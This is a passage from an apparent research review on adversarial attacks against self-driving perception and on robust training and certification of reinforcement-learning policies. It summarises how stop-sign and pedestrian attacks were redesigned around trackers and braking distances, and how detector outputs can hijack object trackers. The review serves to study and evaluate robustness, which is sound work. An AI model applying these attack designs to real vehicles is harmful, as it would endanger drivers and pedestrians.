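Fei and colleagues also changed the arm's starting pose and then left the run alone, which is the closest robot test to a one-off disturbance. Average success across the ten models fell from 91% to 31%, and π₀'s fell from 94% to 7%. The models received accurate images throughout, so misleading inputs can't explain the failures. But the new poses were unfamiliar from the first step, so the result shows that the models recover poorly from unfamiliar states, not whether a tiny error would grow. Starting-pose changes as small as Young and Pugeault's 0.0001 would test that directly.

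## Driving tests in which recognition errors did not change the outcome

In most self-driving systems, software combines a network's recognition results from many camera frames before the car brakes, and it can compensate for many recognition errors. This helps explain why the simulated car never ran past the stop line in the tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues mentioned earlier. But the published attacks they tested had little effect at the distances where the braking decision had to be made, and attacks redesigned around the whole system usually succeeded.

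### How a car can miss a sign in many frames and still stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues put printed adversarial stop signs beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away. They ran the video through four detectors and measured how often each found the sign at each distance. They then dropped detections at random in a driving simulator to match those rates. The simulated car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs per setting.

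A tracker sits between the detector and the brakes and keeps a record, called a track, of each object. With the settings from Baidu's Apollo driving software, which the team also tested, the tracker starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row. Until then, it predicts where the sign should be in frames where the detector misses it. The planner prepares to stop for as long as the track exists, so a few missed frames don't matter.

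At 30 mph, the car has to start braking about 15 m from the line to stop in time. One attack hid the sign from the YOLO v3 detector in most frames at 20 to 25 m, but the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m. In every run, the tracker had picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point.

Suppose the camera delivers 20 frames before the braking point, which is one second of driving at 20 frames per second. If the detector finds the sign in 75% of them, independently from frame to frame, the chance of four detections in a row somewhere in that second is 95%. Once a track exists, the chance that the next six frames are all misses is 0.25⁶, or about 0.02%. The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

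| Frames in which the detector finds the sign | Chance that a track starts within 20 frames |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The tracker therefore absorbs errors only while the detector is mostly right. If the detector is mostly wrong, the tracker discards the few correct detections too, and the car does worse than the detector. (Real errors tend to cluster, which the simulation's random dropping doesn't reproduce.)

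### What the 71.2% success rate counts

The most successful attack, on the older detector YOLO v2, hid the sign 71.2% of the time. This figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and at long distances YOLO v2 couldn't find an unaltered sign either. The table gives the share of frames in which two of the detectors found the sign:

| Distance | YOLO v2, clean | YOLO v2, attacked | YOLO v5, clean | YOLO v5, attacked |
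|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 91.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89.4% | 48.4% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52.3% | 3.9% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25.3% | 0% |
| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO v2's miss rate for the clean sign, averaged in the same way, was 66.4%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the clean one. On YOLO v5, the attack raised the miss rate from 26% to 41%, but almost all of the increase occurred beyond 20 m. The lack of violations therefore shows less tolerance than the headline figure suggests, because the attacks caused few errors at distances where errors could have mattered.

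The result also depends on how hard the car can brake. At 35 mph, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop. At a gentler 3.4 m/s², it needs about 36 m, so it must recognise the sign from a distance at which the attack on YOLO v5 hides it completely. With gentle braking, the car committed violations under this attack in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Some of these violations might have happened without the attack, since YOLO v5 often misses an unaltered sign at that distance.

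### Attacks designed around the whole system

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how they chose training images for two of the attacks. Training for earlier attacks used signs of all sizes equally often. On a real approach, most frames show a small, distant sign, because its size in the image is inversely proportional to its distance. Training for the new attacks uses sizes in realistic proportions and concentrates on the stretch of road between the farthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign and the last point at which the car can still brake in time.

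Across six combinations of attack, detector and speed, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 72%. The results exclude speeds at which the car failed to stop even for a clean sign, so those for YOLO v2 cover only 25 mph. Using realistic sizes alone gave a rate of 20%, and concentrating on the critical stretch alone gave 28%. The weakest combination reached 10% only after an extra adjustment to the attack.

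The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign 62.3% of the time, less often than the original attack on YOLO v2 (71.2%). Yet it caused violations in 80% of runs at 30 mph and all runs at 35 mph. It hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m, just before the braking point at 35 mph. A detector's average error rate can therefore be a misleading measure of which attack is more dangerous, much as the action change rate can be for a game-playing policy.

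Even without a redesign, an earlier attack that hides pedestrians from a detector with a pattern on their T-shirts led to collisions in about 47% of runs in the same simulated system. The redesigned version raised this to 82%. The original stop-sign results therefore don't show that trackers protect a car against detection errors in general.

### Memory absorbs missed signs and preserves false ones

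Commercial cars can keep a detected sign in memory for much longer than a simple tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four commercial car models for one to three seconds, hid the signs for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three models still had the sign in memory. An attack needs to succeed only once to make such a car register a sign that isn't there, but hiding a real sign requires the attack to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it.

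If an attack succeeds with probability f at each of m independent moments, the chances are

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = f^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-f)^m$$

With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and faking one works 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to the measured success rates of attacks on detectors whose internals the attacker knew. They calculated that a hiding attack with an average success rate of 56.8% per frame would succeed against 6.6% of signs. For two attacks from a single earlier paper, they calculated success rates of 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for faking one. Acting over time can therefore make a system more or less fragile, depending on which error the attacker wants.

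They also tried three published hiding attacks on the cars. Of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. The attacks had been computed on other networks, so many of them may never have worked on the cars' detectors. The cars also drove at only 5 mph. Memory probably isn't the main reason for the failures, because both successes were against a car that keeps signs in memory, and no attack worked on the one car that doesn't.

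An attacker can exploit a car's object tracker. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, considered a tracker that deletes an object only after the detector misses it in 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds at 30 frames per second. An attack that has an independent 98% chance of hiding the object in each frame has only a 30% chance of hiding it in 60 given consecutive frames. So they moved the detected box slightly to one side instead of erasing it. The tracker estimated that the object was moving and kept predicting that movement after the attack stopped.

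On recorded driving videos, attacks that altered three frames in a row succeeded against the tracker nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. A tenth of a second of false input could leave the system tracking a car that wasn't there for two seconds. Meanwhile, the real car would be missing until the tracker had detected it six times in a row. These tests measured the tracker's output and did not include driving.

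### How rarely researchers test the whole system

Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on the security of AI in self-driving cars, covering 63 attacks and defences. For 74.6% of these, the researchers tested only the component, such as the detector, and did not check whether the car drove differently. Only 7.4% of studies of camera-based object detection tested the whole system, whereas all the drone security attack studies in an earlier review did.

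The paper's own simulations covered 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. Two of three well-known stop-sign attacks never caused a violation, and the third did so only at 10 mph, the lowest speed. A slow car spends more frames near the sign, and these extra time steps helped the attack cause enough missed detections in a row to delete the sign's track.

Tests of whole systems still seem to be a small part of the field. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 1,125 candidate papers, of which 21 were highly relevant to attacks on a whole vehicle. Some newer studies test both recognition and the whole system, including *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which simulated pedestrians wear adversarial T-shirts.

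### Networks that go straight from pixels to actions

Much of this protection disappears if a single network without memory chooses each action from the current image. Suppose such a network should brake at 6 metres per second squared from 30 mph, but an attack makes it miss the sign in a quarter of the frames, spread evenly. It then brakes only three quarters of the time, and the car needs 20 m to stop instead of 15 m. With Apollo's tracker settings, the same error rate would usually not affect the stop. The network could still stop within 15 m only by braking harder once it detected that the line was too close.

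Steering allows more correction, because when a car drifts to one side, the lane appears at a new angle in the camera image and the policy can steer back. The same kind of feedback makes errors fade in stable control tasks. Random errors to the left and right also partly cancel, but an attacker can push the steering in the same direction in every frame.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested a system of this kind on a small robot car. One network converts each camera image into a target point on the road, and a simple controller steers towards it. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds without the attack and eight seconds with it. The errors did affect the steering, whose average deviation from normal rose from 0.018 without an attack to 0.272 under FGSM and 0.419 under PGD.

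The perturbation budget was very large, though, at about 57 brightness levels per pixel. PGD started from random noise within that budget, and its ten small steps could then move each pixel by only about 6 levels, so much of its effect may have come from the noise. PGD also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, because computing the perturbations overloaded the car's processor. The slowdown probably explains little of the deviation, since an attack that only delayed the frames slowed the system even more but gave a deviation of just 0.067. Nguyen and colleagues didn't record whether the car left its lane or hit anything, so the large change in steering is not evidence of a failed drive.

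In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) did measure the outcome, but without an attacker. They tested three networks that steer from camera images, first on fixed sequences of images and then in a simulator where each steering command changed the next image. Large errors on the fixed images always led to serious lane departures. But many departures also occurred in scenarios where those errors had been small, because small steering errors added up during the drive. Two of the three networks had a memory of earlier frames, so memory alone doesn't keep errors from affecting the outcome. A stop-sign tracker works partly because the sign stays in one place and the car makes only one decision about it, whereas lane keeping requires constant correction.

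Newer driving models can also change course under attack when their actions affect what they see next. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a model that produces written reasoning and a planned path. In simulations with this feedback, attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases with the first version and 48% with the second. An altered path is not always dangerous, but in drives that were already unsafe without an attack, the attacked car tended to enter the wrong lane or leave the road earlier.

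## The comparison after training for robustness

Robust training removes much of the fragility that standard DQNs show under tiny perturbations. In four Atari games, DQNs trained with a penalty for changing their actions under perturbation kept nearly all of their scores at ε = 1/255, while standard DQNs lose almost all of theirs at that size. Robustly trained image classifiers still lose a large share of their accuracy, but usually under perturbations up to eight times as large. This comparison is rough because researchers train and test the two kinds of model on different images, with different perturbation sizes and attacks.

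### A penalty on changed actions

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss of return shrinks with D, the largest change in action probabilities that a perturbation can cause. They therefore train the policy to keep that change small, by minimising

$$\text{ordinary loss} + \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} d(s, \hat{s})$$

Here d measures how much the policy's behaviour differs between the true state s and the perturbed observation ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

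For a policy with continuous actions, the network outputs an average action μ(s), and the policy adds random noise with a fixed spread σ. With a single motor, the penalty is

$$d(s, \hat{s}) = \frac{(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and D is at most √(d/2). If a perturbation moves the average action by 0.1 and σ is 0.5, then d is 0.02 and D is at most 10%. If σ is only 0.1, the same movement makes d 0.5, and the bound on D rises to 50%.

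A DQN needs a different penalty. Its D is either 0 or 1, which gives training no slope to follow. Zhang and colleagues use the lead of the preferred action a* instead:

$$d(s, \hat{s}) = \max\left\{\max_{a \neq a^*} Q(\hat{s}, a) - Q(\hat{s}, a^*),\; -c\right\}$$

Suppose the worst perturbed frame gives the preferred action a value of 5.0 and the runner-up 4.8. The penalty is then −0.2, and training can lower it by widening the lead until the lead reaches c.

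A fixed margin conflicts with accurate value estimates when actions have nearly equal values. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the margin c was 1 in this method. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.04, their estimates can differ by 1 only if at least one estimate is wrong, and they blame this for the overestimated Q-values in Freeway. Their own method, RADIAL, computes the range of values each action could take under perturbation and penalises overlap between the ranges. It multiplies each overlap by the current difference in value and sets the margin to half that difference, so swaps between nearly equal actions add almost nothing to the loss.

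Both methods need the worst perturbation at every training step. Zhang and colleagues tried searching for it with an attack, which can miss it, and computing an upper bound on the penalty, which always covers the worst case. The bounds also provide certificates. In RoadRunner, the DQN trained with PGD scored 34,032 without an attack and 20,402 under attack, while the one trained with bounds scored about 44,600 in both cases. Training with bounds took about 50 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 for a standard DQN.

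### Why adversarial training carried over poorly

Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, adds perturbed images to the training data. A slightly altered image of a truck still shows a truck, so the right label is known in advance. A DQN has no such label and learns from its own estimates of future reward, which change throughout training. An attack during play also changes the situations it learns from. Oikarinen and colleagues give the lack of a fixed training set as one reason few defences for classifiers had been adapted to policies.

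Zhang and colleagues tested an early version by Behzadan and Munir that attacks half of the frames during training. These are the scores without an attack and under 10-step PGD at ε = 1/255, next to those of DQNs trained with the margin penalty and bounds:

| Game | Adversarial training, clean | Attacked | Margin penalty, clean | Attacked | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.1 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
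| Freeway | 25.4 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,126 | 9 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 22,944 | 14 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

Adversarial training gave almost no protection and also lowered scores when there was no attack. It did even worse in continuous control. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a standard PPO policy earned 3,168 points without an attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. With adversarial training on half the steps, the policy earned 174 points without an attack and 42 under the strongest.

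The attack used to train these PPO policies is partly responsible for their poor results. It searched for an observation that the network scored as a bad situation. Such an observation doesn't necessarily make the policy act badly in its actual situation, so the training may have disrupted learning without exposing the policy to its most harmful errors.

The Atari tests were also simpler than standard ones. Zhang and colleagues gave each DQN one frame instead of four, which should make tight bounds easier to compute, and trained for only 6 million frames, far fewer than is usual for Atari DQNs. The certification rates are for small networks in four games, so a 2020 result for Pong is weak evidence about a modern robot policy that processes several camera images.

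### RoadRunner beyond the training budget

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested larger budgets. All the robust agents below trained at ε = 1/255, and the attack was again 10-step PGD:

| RoadRunner agent | Clean | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DQN with Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
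| Standard A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| RADIAL A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

The RADIAL DQN's apparent tolerance of perturbations three times as large as those it trained on depends on the attack. In a separate test with PA-AD, the attack that learns to minimise return, a RADIAL DQN averaged about 39,000 points without an attack, 38,214 at its training budget of ε = 1/255, and 1,366 at 3/255. Even random noise at 3/255 lowered its average to 23,766.

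Oikarinen and colleagues saw signs of weakness in PGD themselves, because some agents scored slightly higher under attack than without one.

They also trained policies with much larger networks on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The policies learned on 200 levels and then played levels drawn from the full range, which resembles testing a classifier on new images. On the full range in the game Fruitbot, PGD attacks at ε = 5/255 cut a standard PPO policy's score from 26.1 to 8.5 and the RADIAL policy's from 26.1 to 25.8, so RADIAL's robustness carried over to new levels, at least under PGD.

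### Robust classifiers at 8/255

Researchers usually test robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 classifier, which was trained at the same ε, kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD, or 52% of its clean accuracy. By 2024, the best classifiers on RobustBench had passed 70% accuracy at that ε under stronger attacks.

Adjusting for input size narrows the apparent gap in robustness between a policy that holds up at 1/255 and a classifier that holds up at 8/255. By the √n rule from the theory of input dimension, 5/255 on a single Atari frame corresponds to about 7.6/255 on a CIFAR-10 image. At 5/255, the RADIAL DQNs kept 100% of their score in Pong, 88% in Freeway and BankHeist, and 54% in RoadRunner. These results are at least as good as the 2017 classifier's. However, the conversion is rough because robust training weakens the effect of input size, and the PA-AD attack left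 the RoadRunner agent with only 3% of its score at a smaller budget.

Neither budget shows which task is harder, because a budget is large or small only relative to the differences between inputs that have different right answers. In Pong, a robust policy has to find a bright ball on a flat background, and a change of eight brightness levels can't hide it. A robust classifier has to recognise cats in many poses and kinds of light without relying on faint patterns that a perturbation can erase, so its task could well be harder even if both models faced the same ε.

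The scores also use different standards. Accuracy under attack compares the classifier's answer with the true label, while the action certification rate compares the policy's action with its own action on the clean input. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would never change its answer under attack, but it would be right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

Something similar happened to some of the policies. Oikarinen and colleagues used an alternative loss to train one Freeway DQN, and 100% of its actions were certified. It scored 21.75 at every budget, compared with 33.9 for a standard DQN. When they raised RADIAL's required margin from half to three quarters of the difference in value, the RoadRunner score fell to 4,870 and stayed there under every attack. They think this policy had collapsed into simple behaviour, and the attacks did not change its score because it barely responded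 to what was on the screen.

### Return lost to robustness

Collapse is an extreme case of a more general cost. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained PPO policies against the strongest attacker they could compute, which tries to minimise return. They compared these with ordinary PPO policies and with their own method, BARPO, on four simulated bodies. Each pair gives the clean return and the lowest return under six attacks, for the median of 17 trained agents:

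| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training made the policies far more robust but reduced their clean return by 32% to 72%. The Ant policy's return barely fell under attack, mainly because training had already left it low.

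The team argues that this loss of return comes from the training process. In their theory, the attacker may use only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. The best policy without an attacker is then also the best policy with one, so a policy never has to give up return to be robust. The three-state task described earlier breaks this condition, because the attacker there can make a state look like one that needs a different action. But training improves a policy in small steps, and a strong attacker makes many of the intermediate policies fail. Training then stops at a cautious policy because every small change makes the result worse. In one of their small tasks, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

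BARPO weakens the attacker during training by having it pick the perturbation that changes the action probabilities most, instead of the one that lowers return most. It also mixes in some ordinary training. Together, these changes recovered nearly all of the lost return, but the BARPO policies still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the worst attack. Some of this remaining loss may be unavoidable, because the theory doesn't guarantee that the budgets in these tests satisfy its condition.

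Schott and colleagues similarly scale perturbations so that the task stays solvable. In their earlier example, a policy could train under a strong perturbation on open ground but would need a much weaker one on the narrow bridge. A single ε for the whole run may be too weak for the policy to learn from in one place and strong enough to make success impossible in another.

### Certifying an action and certifying a return

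An action certificate covers one network and one observation, and its proof doesn't involve the game. For continuous actions, the certificate is a range that contains the perturbed action. Each motor command in Hopper lies between −1 and 1, and Zhang and colleagues' bounds on the perturbed command spanned 1.45 on average for a standard policy and 0.025 for a penalised one.

A certificate for a policy's return has to cover every state an attack could lead to. If every action in a run is certified, an attacker can't change the run, so its return is guaranteed too. Zhang and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the starting positions they tested, just as a classifier's certified accuracy covers only its test images. If even one action isn't certified, an attack on it may lead to states where no one has checked the actions.

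The share of certified actions therefore predicts the return poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues' robust A3C agent for Pong had certificates for only 75.5% of its actions, but its greedy worst-case return was 21, the maximum.

A different method adds random noise to everything the policy observes, which avoids tracing the branches. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) use it in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* to compute certified lower bounds on return. The attacker has one budget ε for the whole run. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* had already proved that, even if the attacker adapts during the run, the worst case is no worse than spending the entire budget on the first observation.

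If the noise has standard deviation σ, an attack of total size ε changes the distribution of noisy observations by at most

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the average return can't fall by more than this amount. In the LunarLander tests σ was 0.05, so the largest possible loss is 8% of the range at ε = 0.01, 38% at 0.05 and 95% at 0.2. The full method uses the returns from many sampled runs to compute the bound, which holds with 99% confidence.

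This guarantee doesn't cover the attacks in the Atari experiments. A change of 1/255 to every pixel of an 84 by 84 frame has a Euclidean size of 0.33, and the same change over 1,000 frames has a total size of about 10.4. Limiting the loss to half the range would require noise with a σ of about 7.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and no policy could play with that much noise. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with noise added, which may play worse than the original.

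Li, Panda and Xiang also found that cautious training can improve the certified return. They trained policies to prefer runs with predictable returns and varied the strength of that preference. In LunarLander, certified returns rose with caution up to a point and then fell. A possible explanation comes from a machine-maintenance task, in which a cautious policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a misread sensor is less likely to make it miss a necessary repair. A policy that is too cautious wastes money on repairs the machine doesn't need.

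### Was a lack of smoothness the cause?

The penalties improve robustness, but their success doesn't prove what caused the fragility. RADIAL gives the cleanest comparison, because Oikarinen and colleagues started from Zhang and colleagues' trained standard DQN and continued training it with the new loss. The network design, the game, the number of inputs and the length of the run all stayed the same, but the RoadRunner score under PGD at 1/255 rose from 0 to 44,445. So none of these features makes collapse inevitable at that perturbation size, and the learned weights must matter a great deal.

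It is less clear which property of the weights matters. The penalty for DQNs can fall because the outputs change less with the input, because the action gap (the preferred action's lead over the next best) is larger, or both. Oikarinen and colleagues found that removing overlap without also requiring a margin didn't make the agents robust enough, which suggests that the action gap matters too. Longer training and different behaviour could also contribute. For instance, a policy might learn to avoid situations where one wrong action loses a lot of reward. Measuring the action gap and how much the outputs change with the input, before and after training, would help separate these explanations.

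Some policies trained without a robustness penalty also keep most of their score under attack. The standard A3C agent kept 90% of its RoadRunner score at ε = 1/255 and all of its Pong score even at 3/255. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent uses a type of layer that ignores many small input changes and its training involves more randomness. In HalfCheetah, their standard PPO policy scored 5,180 under an attack with ε = 0.075, while the RADIAL policy scored 4,480. The standard policy scored lower than the RADIAL policy only when ε was doubled to 0.15.

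Even if a lack of smoothness did cause the DQNs to collapse, that wouldn't by itself make policies more fragile than classifiers. Ordinary classifiers also fail under small perturbations and improve with robust training. Smoothness would explain a difference between the two only if standard DQNs were less smooth than standard classifiers, relative to the gaps between their outputs. The success of a penalty tested only on DQNs can't show that.
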